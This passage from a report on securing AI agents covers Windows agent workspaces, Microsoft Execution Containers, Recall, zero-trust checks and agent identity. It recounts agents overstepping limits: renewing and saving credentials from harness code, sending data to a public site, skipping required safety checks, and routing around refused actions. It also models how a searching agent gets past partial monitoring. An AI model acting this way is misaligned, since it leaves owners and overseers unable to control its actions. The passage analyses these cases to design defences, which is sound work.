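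The applications that Copilot Actions operates also run under this account. If the agent opens a document editor, the editor has the agent's permissions, so the agent doesn't gain the programmer's access by working through another program. Agents that integrate with Windows must be signed by a trusted source, which lets Microsoft block one that turns out to be malicious or badly made.

The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, with its own desktop and a limited view of the user's. The user can watch the agent or take over. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* explains that the first version of the workspace is a separate Windows session, which is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. Most of this is ordinary multi-user security, which is an advantage. Microsoft says the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, and that it will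 fix flaws in them under its usual policy.

The separate account still gives the agent access to some things nobody chose to share. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a forum copy of Microsoft's early instructions, notes that agent accounts can open any folder that all authenticated users can open and use any application installed for everyone. Those permissions may never have mattered on a laptop with one owner, but somebody needs to review them once there is an agent account.

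### Consent for six folders

Microsoft has already changed the rules for agents' access to personal files once. Under the early instructions, turning on the experimental setting gave agents read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music folders. The only way to restrict this access was to turn the setting off.

Windows Latest (2025) reported in December that Microsoft had updated its instructions after the publication asked about them. An agent must now ask before using these folders, and the user decides separately for each agent. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*, the user can allow access once, allow it always, or refuse.

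The permission covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help sorting holiday photographs must also give the agent access to Documents, which may hold contracts and tax returns. This is much broader than the single-use permission for one exact action that Wu and colleagues proposed. "Always allow" also stores the user's answer, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, and that answer still applies when the agent's next task is quite different.

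Asking each time could cause the same approval fatigue that Anthropic found among Claude Code users. A prompt for a single folder would be more useful than either current choice, because a user who granted access to "Pictures" would rarely need to be asked again and would risk less by approving without much thought.

### How an execution container works

The agent workspace was originally for Copilot Actions. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available in October 2026, are meant for any developer's agent. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), starts from the principle that an agent "cannot be its own security authority."

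Its example is a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and write the website's code, and it may need to read the production server's settings to understand how the site runs. It might also try to change those settings as the quickest way to finish, which could be a sensible step towards the goal even if the developer never meant to allow it. With MXC, the developer lists the code as readable and writable and the settings as read-only, and the container is designed to block any change to the settings, whatever the model outputs.

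Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June 2026 preview and traced how such a policy takes effect:

1. The developer writes a configuration file with the command to run, the folders it may read or write, its network access, and its access to things like the clipboard.
2. A program supplied with MXC reads the file and selects a type of container.
3. It translates the policy into the controls that this container uses.
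4. It runs the command inside the container and returns the output.

The default container on Windows gives the command a security identity that starts with almost no access. Firewall rules apply to that identity alone, so they can restrict the agent's code without affecting the programmer's browser. Other limits can stop the code from reading the clipboard or sending keystrokes to other windows. In the standard version of this container, MXC creates the process suspended and attaches the limits before letting it run. This avoids the kind of start-up gap that Claude Code had.

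The same policy can take effect in different ways on different computers. MXC passes the whole policy to the operating system in one call on Windows versions that support this. Otherwise, it assembles the restrictions itself, and in one fallback it writes temporary permissions onto the user's files and removes them afterwards. Holmwood expected the single call to become the standard method. That would be an improvement, because less would depend on MXC's own code being correct.

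According to Microsoft's announcement, nothing inside the container can control the policy, so generated code cannot give itself more access. This addresses one of the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found, where agents could write to their own settings. But the developer chooses whether the container holds the entire agent, the harness, a plugin, or just the code that the model generates. If only the generated code is inside, the harness still runs with the user's permissions, and the protection depends on the harness sending every piece of generated code to the container.

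### Levels of isolation

One policy format is meant to work with several kinds of isolation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) set out the following range in June:

| Level | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Limits on a process in the user's own session | Coding agents that need quick responses | Early preview planned |
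| Session isolation | A separate account and Windows session, with its own clipboard and input devices | Long tasks alongside the user's work | Early preview planned, without interactive sessions at first |
| Micro-virtual machine | The hypervisor, with a small system image | Sensitive data or untrusted outside code | Planned |
| Linux container | Operating system limits, through Windows' support for Linux | Agents built with Linux tools | Planned |
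| Windows 365 for Agents | A separate PC in the cloud | Large groups of agents that a company manages | Available, with MXC support planned |

Process isolation is fast, but the agent's code shares the user's session. Session isolation gives the code a different account. Holmwood found in the preview code that Windows creates a new agent user, shares the requested folders with it, starts a session, runs the program, and removes the user at the end. The new user can't open the programmer's profile by default, so someone has to grant it access to each of the programmer's folders explicitly.

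Microsoft's stated reason for adding micro-virtual machines is that research shows language models getting better at escaping from sandboxes. A hypervisor is harder to escape than a process boundary, so the stronger options could matter most for the most capable agents. However, a developer who wants a responsive product has reason to choose the weakest option.

In the preview's documentation, Microsoft also warned that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. General availability suggests that Microsoft now considers MXC ready for ordinary use. It doesn't commit Microsoft to fixing every escape from every type of container, so a company that relies on MXC should find out which types Microsoft's servicing policy covers.

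### Opting in

MXC contains only agents whose developers have built it in. By June 2026, GitHub's Copilot CLI had adopted process isolation and OpenClaw was using MXC on Windows. OpenAI, Nvidia and the makers of Manus and Hermes Agent were working with Microsoft on it. A coding agent that doesn't use MXC still runs with whatever permissions its account has, so in the graph MXC is a chokepoint for only some of the agents on the laptop.

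Companies can control more of this than individual owners can. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that policies for MXC would come "soon" to Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. They were in private preview by 20 November, according to *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026). An administrator can apply a policy to every known MXC-enabled agent or to particular ones, and set folder access to denied, read-only or read-write.

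The policies apply to agents that request an MXC container from Windows. Nair says companies have to use compliance rules and other security controls for unwanted agents. A company that wanted complete mediation would therefore need to require containers for compatible agents, and find and block the rest. Agent 365, Microsoft's management service for agents, can discover some agents on Windows computers, beginning with OpenClaw. A company may have far more agents than it has approved, as CrowdStrike's customer discovered.

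Administrators also need to distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. This is fairly easy under session isolation, because the agent has its own account. A coding agent more often shares the user's session, and Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tags that mark its processes as the agent's. According to the October announcement, Entra, Microsoft's identity service, would "soon" help to separate the two. In Nair's example of why this matters, a company may block an employee's laptop from company mail because the laptop fails a security check, but the employee could ask an agent to fetch the same messages.

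A personal laptop usually has no administrator apart from its owner, so the agent's developer writes the policy, and the owner may not know what it permits. The policy still protects the owner if the model makes a mistake or follows planted instructions, but it offers little protection from a developer who asks for more access than the agent needs.

### Declared actions on Apple and Android devices

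Apple and Google have put more emphasis on actions that applications choose to offer. With Apple's App Intents framework, a developer declares the actions an application can perform, such as creating a note or sending a message, and Siri can then request them. The application's own code handles each request and can refuse it, ask the user to confirm, or require the user to unlock the device first.

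Android 16, released in 2025, introduced a similar system called AppFunctions. An application lists functions that an assistant may call, and the assistant needs a special permission to call them. In both designs, the assistant's calls still go through the application's own checks. A monitor can also judge a request such as "send this message to this person" much more easily than a tap at a certain point on the screen.

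Declared actions cover only what developers have declared, so Apple and Google have also looked at using the screen to get information or control applications. In 2024, Apple announced plans for a new Siri that would be aware of what was on the screen. Google announced in early 2026 that its assistant, Gemini, would operate some Android applications through their ordinary screens, starting with services such as food delivery and taxis. The user can watch and take over, and Gemini is supposed to ask before a purchase. This approach works with applications that have declared no actions, but an application may not be able to tell that a tap came from an assistant. The assistant then decides which steps need consent, rather than the application.

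The two systems also differ in what leaves the device. Android can run a small Gemini model locally through a system service that has no direct internet access, and sends more demanding requests to Google's servers. Apple handles some requests on the device and sends others to its Private Cloud Compute servers. Under the design Apple published in 2024, the company makes the software for these servers available for inspection, and a device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a published version. By default, Siri asks the user before passing a question to ChatGPT.

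Private Cloud Compute reverses the usual direction of remote attestation by having the vendor's server provide the evidence and the user's device accept or reject it. Researchers can examine the published software, which is more than most cloud services allow. However, the user's device also runs Apple's operating system, so users still depend on Apple to perform the check and to send no data by another route.

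### Signal and Windows Recall

The sharpest dispute over system-level access concerns Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the images later, for example to find a web page they only vaguely remember. It can't carry out tasks, but it needs the same access to the screen as an assistant that can.

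Security researchers soon found that the first version of Recall stored text from its screenshots in a database that other programs under the user's account could read. Microsoft postponed the release and, in September 2024, described a new design that made Recall opt-in and removable. Windows now encrypts the screenshots with keys protected by the laptop's security chip and processes them in an enclave. To open them, users must identify themselves with Windows Hello, which checks their face, fingerprint or PIN. Recall also tries to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users can exclude applications and websites. Microsoft began a general release in April 2025.

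The encrypted messaging service Signal objected again the following month. Its application encrypts messages between devices and can delete them after a set time, but Recall can capture a message while it is on the screen, and that copy can remain after both people's applications have deleted the message. Signal complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper setting to keep their applications out of Recall. So it made its Windows application mark its window as protected content, which leaves the window blank in screenshots. Windows has this feature mainly to stop people copying films. Signal acknowledged that the protection could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, and it let users switch it off.

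Microsoft argues that users decide whether to use Recall. It is off until someone turns it on, the screen images stay on the laptop, and Microsoft says it does not receive them or share them with anyone. The redesign answers the criticism of the first version by making the stored images much harder for other programs to steal. It is reasonable to let owners keep a searchable record of their own screens if they want one.

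But the sender of a disappearing message can't control whether the recipient uses Recall. A recipient could always photograph the screen, which limits what any messaging application can guarantee, but Recall makes the copy automatically, perhaps on the laptop of someone who turned it on months ago for a different purpose. Encryption and the enclave protect the image only after Windows has taken it, so they don't address Signal's objection. A setting that let applications exclude themselves from Recall would address most of it, with very little loss to Recall's users.

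An application can do little on its own to protect its windows. Signal's remedy works because Windows enforces the mark on the window. If a later version of Windows let a system assistant read protected windows, Signal could not prevent it.

### The vendor as monitor and monitored

Microsoft sees the operating system as the right place to control agents. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, quotes Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, calling Windows "the most secure platform for agents". Davuluri has a commercial interest in that claim, but the technical argument is strong. Local agents normally have to go through the kernel to reach a file or a network connection. The system vendor can put a check there, ship it to hundreds of millions of computers, and turn it on by default. No model provider can do that, and few computer owners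 could build such a check themselves.

Signal considers the operating system vendor's position dangerous because a vendor that can see every agent's actions can also see everything else, and users have no independent component on the device to check the vendor. Even a monitor from another company would run on the vendor's kernel and receive only the information that kernel supplied.

These readings concern different failures, and the evidence supports each reading for the failure it concerns. When the assistant makes a mistake or obeys a planted instruction, it matters little that one company wrote both the assistant and the kernel. They are separate components, and in either case the model in the agent workspace has no more power over the kernel than any other standard user. Microsoft applies the same reasoning to agents on servers, warning that a control within the agent's reach is "just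 one tool call away from being bypassed".

The separate account does not protect users from the vendor's own decisions, because the vendor can change what the account may do. The vendor changed the rules for the six folders by editing a support page, after questions from a news site. That change favoured users, but a later update could just as easily widen the access, and an ordinary user might not notice.

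Checks on the vendor must therefore come mostly from outside the device. Researchers can inspect published code, and Microsoft has released MXC as open source. But Holmwood could not determine what privileges the agent user has under session isolation, because the published code did not include the part of Windows that grants them. A company can record what its laptops send over the network, although encryption may hide the contents. Regulators and courts can demand documents that no technical test would reveal.

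A vendor could also reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust by running its own assistants in the same containers it offers to everyone else. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already does this with Copilot CLI, so anyone who tests those containers also tests the limits on one of Microsoft's own agents. Such tests would not cover a system service that reads the screen from outside any container, which is the part of the system that most needs outside inspection.

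## Zero-trust architecture and checks at the resource

Much of what an agent could damage is not on the laptop. The programmer's code may be in a repository on the employer's server, the mail on a mail server and the money at a bank. Each service can check incoming requests on machines that neither the agent nor the laptop's owner controls. In the graph, this check is on the last edge before the resource, so it covers every path from the laptop, including paths nobody has found. Companies first built such checks for human employees, under the name zero trust.

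### The failure of the network perimeter

Companies used to protect internal services mainly with a firewall around their network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) points out that an attacker who gets through the firewall has fairly easy access to everything behind it. Anderson made much the same complaint in 1972 about barriers around shared computers. Mobile devices and cloud services have also made the edge of the network hard to locate.

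Google was early to abandon this model on a large scale. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the change to Operation Aurora, a 2009 cyberattack. Google moved its internal applications onto the public internet and stopped granting access because a connection came from the office.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google controlled access to its applications. Google assigned each application a minimum level of trust, and a central program rated every device. When an employee opened an application, a gateway in front of it queried an access control engine, which allowed or denied the request based on the device's rating, the user's credentials and the application requested. A laptop without a critical security update might be able to reach only the services that would repair it. A change in a device's rating typically took effect at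 the gateways in under a second.

The design depended on an accurate list of devices, and keeping that list accurate took a lot of work. Google combined data from more than 15 sources, with about three million changes a day, and a typing error or a swapped part could lock an employee out. When Osborn and colleagues examined network traffic before applying the new rules, they found that some services Google had supposedly shut down were still running. If Google could lose track of its own services, an ordinary company probably can't list every path its agents use.

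### Separating the decision from the enforcement

*Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US standards agency NIST, turned these ideas into a general model. It assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network, so a request from the office gets no more trust than one from a café. A policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection.

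The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which tells the enforcement point to carry it out. The engine can use remote attestation and information about the user, the device, the time and current attacks. Separating decisions from enforcement lets a company put simple enforcement points next to many resources and keep its rules in one place. But the trusted computing base then includes the decision point and every source of information it relies on.

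NIST compares an enforcement point to airport security. Everyone who has passed the checkpoint may walk around the departure area, which NIST calls an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint can't apply rules to people who have already passed it, so the zone behind it should be as small as possible. Checking access to each repository leaves a smaller zone than checking only at the entrance to the code server.

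Under NIST's principles, a company grants access for each session, with the fewest permissions the task needs, and access to one resource doesn't automatically give access to another. The company should keep monitoring the session and may check again while it is open. This is looser than Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every access needs a check. The difference may matter more for an agent, which could make thousands of requests in a session, than for an employee who opens a few documents in an hour. The newer designs for agents therefore decide whether to allow each action.

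NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles, with no technical specification for a product to comply with, so calling a product "zero trust" doesn't establish which of these checks it performs. NIST has worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems.

### Identifying the agent

For the employer's repository, a check at the resource answers much of the argument about endpoints. The programmer might modify the harness, switch to an open-weight model or use a second computer, but the server still checks the request. The agent's developer, as premise (3) claims, no longer has a place to check everything, but the repository's protection never depended on that developer.

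The server needs a reliable way to identify who is asking. NIST included software among the subjects that request access, but in 2020 it called the authentication of AI and other software agents that manage security "an open issue". It warned that such an agent might need only a simple key where a person would need a second proof of identity. An attacker could also trick the agent into using authority that the attacker lacked, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

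In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents and asked for comments. The paper is an early step, well short of a standard. AAuth, a proposed protocol, would give each running copy of an agent its own identity. It was at draft 09 in July 2026.

### One task from credential to log

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes how a company could use existing identity standards for agents in the meantime. Silverlock's article is on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells network security services. Its example is an agent that runs every night for a finance team. The agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the team's messaging channel. The first request goes through five stages:

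1. **Identity.** A scheduler starts the task. The system looks up the permissions that a person approved for this kind of task and removes any that whoever started it does not have. What remains is the most the agent can do during the next ten minutes.
2. **Credential.** An identity broker issues a credential that names the agent, the task and the person or system it acts for. It expires with the task, and it works only with a second key that the harness holds and the model never receives.
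3. **Decision.** The harness writes out the complete request for the report, including every detail that affects its scope. An access engine checks it against the task's permissions.
4. **Action.** The harness sends exactly the request that the engine approved. This matters because the usual proof that a sender holds the second key covers a request's address and method but not its contents.
5. **Log.** The system records who acted for whom, what the agent read or changed, and which rule allowed it. It doesn't rely on the model's own account.

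The processor's report is confidential, so before the harness passes it to the model, the system withdraws the agent's access to the processor, including a support service the agent could have used for exceptions. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Silverlock calls this mechanism a Trust Ratchet because a task can lose permissions but never regain them.

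Suppose a ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. If the agent tries to follow it, the harness stops the attachment, and the network separately blocks a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some totals, with no free text. The ratchet is a version of Schneider's ban on sending after reading, with one narrow exception. The fixed format resembles the standard bill that Lampson suggested to limit leaks.

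Silverlock gives no measurements and acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination, an output format that is too broad or a path outside the checks. The harness and network checks are also on the agent's side of the connection. A company can impose them on agents it runs, but the owner of a personal laptop could remove them. The processor and the messaging service would still apply their own checks, but the restrictions that depend on what the agent has read would be lost.

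Access is harder to control when an agent serves several people. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent in their shared channel could repeat to Bob what it learned for Alice. The agent could limit itself to what both may see, but that makes it less useful. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end.

### Infrastructure that rejects other credentials

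A company's own servers can go further and reject every change that did not come through an approved route. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The agent has no credential that can change anything. It proposes a change, and a separate admission system checks the proposal and signs a certificate for it. The broker checks the certificate, obtains a short-lived credential, makes the change and records the result. The company configures its infrastructure to reject all changes except those from the broker and from separate emergency accounts for people.

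In one example, an agent asks to open a firewall port for part of the company's network. The admission system approves, but somebody then shuts down that part of the network. Before acting, the broker compares the network's current state with its state at approval, finds the difference and refuses. It also refuses if the request doesn't match the certificate, if the certificate has expired or if an agent has already used it. This is close to the execution grant that Wu and colleagues proposed, with the important addition that the resource itself rejects changes made without the broker.

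He and Yu evaluated their own system, which is part of a project called OpenKedge. They measured the delay on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, and on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The figures are medians in milliseconds:

| Type of change | Direct request | Added by the broker | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kubernetes workload | 12.5 | 28.2 | 40.7 |
| AWS firewall rule | 85.0 | 136.9 | 221.9 |

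The paper's conclusion gives the AWS delay as 195 milliseconds, but the separate steps add up to 136.9. Either figure is small for a firewall change. More than half of the AWS delay comes from looking up the current state of the network, so a company that skipped this lookup to save time would lose the protection in the firewall example.

The broker blocked every request it should have in nine kinds of test, each with 1,000 cases. The tests included altered requests, reused certificates and a failure of the service that revokes certificates. Revocation needed up to 5.2 seconds to take full effect, because the broker caches the last answer for a few seconds. A temporary AWS credential also lasts at least 15 minutes, although He and Yu limit what it can do.

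None of the nine tests had an agent try to bypass the broker and change the infrastructure directly. The paper's security proof assumes that such an attempt would fail. This is reasonable if the company has set its permissions correctly, since AWS and Kubernetes ordinarily refuse unknown credentials. But an agent could bypass the broker through a single forgotten account that has permission to make changes. He and Yu acknowledge that removing all such permissions from an existing system is complicated.

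The system controls changes but not reads, so it would not stop an agent from leaking data it is allowed to read. If the admission system approves a harmful change, the broker will carry it out. If the broker stops working, agents cannot make any changes.

### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by two Microsoft engineers, describes what can happen when an agent has access to credentials and to the software that manages them. It reports on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems.

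During an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credential expired. The agent read the source code of its harness, worked out how to request a new login and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new credentials to a file. The agent was trying to finish its job, and nobody had attacked it. A check at GitHub would have been little help, because the new credentials were genuine.

In another incident, the agent needed to read text in a screenshot and had no tool for it, so it sent the image to a free public website. After incidents like these, Microsoft moved the harness, credentials and rules out of the environment where the agent's code runs. It put that code in a small virtual machine that can connect only to approved destinations.

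The agent's tools still have to log in to services such as GitHub. A tool now receives a handle, a meaningless string that a proxy outside the virtual machine exchanges for a real credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for pushing a branch to one repository can't be used to push to another on the same site. This is narrower than approving a whole domain, which let files leak from Claude Cowork.

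According to Microsoft, the real credential never enters the virtual machine, but its *Security overview* is less clear. One passage says a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs in the virtual machine, while another says tool code never handles tokens. A customer who relies on the stronger claim should find out which description applies. Neither document includes measurements, and Microsoft sells the product.

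Better control of credentials would not have prevented a third incident. An agent had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, the logging service failed. The agent's memory contained a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, so it shut the machine down without finishing the checks. It had permission to do this, so it would have passed any identity check.

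Microsoft says its current production policy requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would also consider the target and the evidence for the action, so low-risk changes can proceed without approval. Its documentation also describes an autonomous mode in which the agent uses its own identity directly. Although the controls are outside the agent's environment, Microsoft recently had to close a gap where an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel.

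Azure SRE Agent runs in Microsoft's cloud, where its owner can't easily access the proxy. A laptop can use the same technique, but then the proxy and its real credentials are on the same machine as the agent. According to the documentation for Infisical's version, an operating system sandbox has to stop the agent from reading the proxy's files or reaching the network except through the proxy.

### Agents that look like their owners

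An agent on a laptop often has no identity of its own. If it works in a browser where its owner is already logged in, the website may receive requests that look like the owner's. A company can require its staff to use separate accounts for their agents, but an online shop has much less power over its customers. NIST says its zero-trust principles do not apply to public, consumer-facing services, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on the public.

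Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over such an agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Mondaq reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to avoid technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

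The central question in the case was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity from using its assistant on Amazon. JOLT Digest explains that the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's permission, which Amazon had withdrawn. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

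This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents under that law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court limited its answer to the facts presented. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had since accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store.

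The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. It did not require Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon can still block the ones it recognises. This gives developers a reason not to identify their agents, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block than one that passes for its owner. Any system of agent identity for public websites will have to deal with this incentive.

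The dispute also shows that a check at the resource serves the resource's owner, whose interests may differ from the customer's. A bank that stops a suspicious transfer usually protects its customer too. But a shop might block an agent because the agent is dangerous or because it ignores advertisements, and the customer may have no way to find out which.

The service would do better to issue a separate credential to an agent acting for a customer. An existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, can produce credentials that name both the agent and the customer. The service could then let the agent fill a basket but require the customer to approve the payment. This would work only if the service and the agent's developer both supported it and the agent could not use the customer's ordinary login instead.

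### Requests that are harmless one at a time

A service can check only the requests it receives. Suppose an agent finds someone's home address in a shop's order history, their holiday dates in a calendar and the name of their alarm company in an email. Each request may be normal for an assistant, but the combined results show when the house will be empty and how its owner protects it. If a different company runs each service, none of them receives all three requests.

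Silverlock's ratchet is a partial answer because it accounts for what the agent has already read during a task, but it works only for requests that pass through the same system. If the owner uses several agents from different companies, each has a separate history. Services could share their logs, but that would create a detailed record of people's lives across many companies, which could be more dangerous than the agents.

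### Files without a remote gatekeeper

No remote service checks what happens to a file on the laptop. An agent can delete the programmer's only copy of a document, or read everything in the mail folder, without sending a request to a server. A company can keep more of its files on servers, but a server can't control what happens to a copy after sending it to the laptop.

Access to some of those local files also weakens the remote checks. If the agent can read the file of saved passwords or copy the browser's login data, it may be able to access the bank or the repository as its owner, and the service would probably accept its requests. The agent can't copy a key held in the laptop's security chip, but if it runs under the owner's account, it may still be able to use the key through the chip. The remote checks then depend on the laptop's operating system to keep the agent away from its owner's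 credentials.

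## How much mediation is enough, and which designs provide it

Premise (1) of the argument about endpoints was that oversight acts only on actions that reach the overseer. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, but it is easily confused with the stronger claim that a check is useless if any path goes around it. If the stronger claim were true, most owners would have no reason to install a monitor, because few can find every path on a laptop. Whether it is true depends largely on what the agent does after a refusal.

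### Ten paths, one unchecked

Suppose an agent can reach a customer database by ten paths, and a monitor checks nine of them and blocks every improper request it receives. If the agent makes a single mistake, and is equally likely to make it on any path, the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of blocking it.

Now suppose the agent keeps trying, and after each refusal picks at random from the paths it hasn't tried. It always gets through in the end. The unchecked path is equally likely to come first, second or tenth in its order, so it needs 5.5 tries on average. More generally, if *u* of *n* paths are unchecked, they divide the *n* − *u* checked paths into *u* + 1 groups of equal average size. The agent has to work through the first group and then make one more try:

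(*n* − *u*) / (*u* + 1) + 1 = (*n* + 1) / (*u* + 1)

If two out of ten paths are unchecked, a persistent agent needs about 3.7 tries on average to find one. Closing one of them would halve the number of accidents but delay the agent by only about two tries.

That delay is useful if someone is watching. Suppose the overseers have an 80 per cent chance of noticing each refused attempt, independently of the others. The chance that five refused attempts all go unnoticed is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. This figure flatters the monitor, because the agent may find the gap before it has made five attempts. One time in ten it picks the unchecked path first, and the overseers have nothing to notice. If they stop the agent the first time they notice anything, its chance of getting through is:

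(1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … + 0.2⁹) / 10 ≈ 0.125

| Paths | Unchecked paths | Chance that one random mistake goes unchecked | Average tries for an agent that searches | Chance that the search succeeds if the first notice stops it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 5.5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 3.7 | 24.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 1.25% |

The last column assumes that the overseers act on what they notice. If they only log it, the search succeeds every time. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to approve or refuse actions, responds automatically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the model and bring in the user, or end the process if no user is present. In the first row of the table, a limit of three would reduce the agent's chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent, even if nobody noticed anything.

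The speed of review also matters. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post about OpenAI's own use of agents, reports that severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. This is fast enough to interrupt an overnight job, but too slow to stop an email. The monitoring covers 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from custom or local setups. Although the gap is tiny across the company, an agent in one of those setups may run entirely unmonitored.

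The calculation also assumes the overseers' failures are independent. If they either notice every attempt or miss every attempt, five attempts go unnoticed 20 per cent of the time instead of 0.032 per cent, and the search in the first row succeeds 28 per cent of the time. Real failures seem to be related. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had allowed, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but had misclassified something the user said as consent. A model that misclassifies a message once will probably do so again on the next attempt.

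### The case for partial mediation

*Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) argues that perfect defences usually cost too much. A bank's safe deposit box protects valuables very well, but people keep few things in one because it is expensive and inconvenient. A sensible owner compares the cost of protection with the expected loss, and accepts some losses. House locks discourage only casual burglars, and the risk of prison discourages many of the rest.

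The burden of mediation matters for agents because people turn off checks that interrupt them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and that about 48 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that allowed any, or almost any, shell command.

A check that covers fewer actions can still stop more of the dangerous ones. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check edits to files in the project, which manual approval does. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts.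 The difference between the testers and auto mode is very large, even though the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

A check that covers nine of the ten paths and catches 89 per cent of the mistakes on them would prevent about 80 per cent of accidents, while one that covers all ten but catches only 13.6 per cent of mistakes would prevent 13.6 per cent of accidents.

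Partial mediation can also limit damage. In *Usable Security*, Lampson (2009) proposed that people use two machines, which could be virtual. The green one holds important data and accepts input only from accountable sources. The red one holds nothing its owner would mind losing, and the owner resets it when something goes wrong. An agent on the red machine could bypass every check there and still do little harm. But to do useful work, an agent would often need to move information between the two machines, and Lampson had no good solution for that.

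Deterrence carries over less well from employees to models. An employee who uses an agent to inflate an expense claim can lose their job, so a fair chance of detection may be enough to keep most employees honest. Nobody can dismiss or fine a model in the same sense. A model might behave better if it expected detection, but that would give no assurance about what it does on a path it believes is unchecked.

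The main objection to partial mediation is that capable agents look for other routes, so the one-in-ten figure is the wrong one to use. They don't have to be hostile to do this. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents used a different tool to complete actions that had been refused. At Anthropic, after Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. OpenAI found its agents too eager to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, although it had detected no sabotage or scheming. When auto mode refuses an action, it sends Claude an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the block, but this works only if Claude cooperates.

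Partial mediation is not enough where one successful bypass can cause serious and permanent harm, such as leaking the keys to a company's servers. It is much easier to defend where each bypass does little damage, someone can reverse it, and repeated attempts lead to a response. Because each resource can be mediated separately, it makes sense to require complete mediation for the few where a single failure would be disastrous and to accept less for the others.

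### Undoing actions instead of preventing them

Anthropic lets auto mode skip checking edits inside a project because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This approach relies on undoing bad edits rather than preventing them. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. Changing a file with a saved copy is therefore reversible, unlike sending an email.

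Many agent systems save checkpoints they can return to after a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use on the next one. But a checkpoint can restore only what the system saved. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of these mechanisms, describes "an outside world that does not roll back with the agent".

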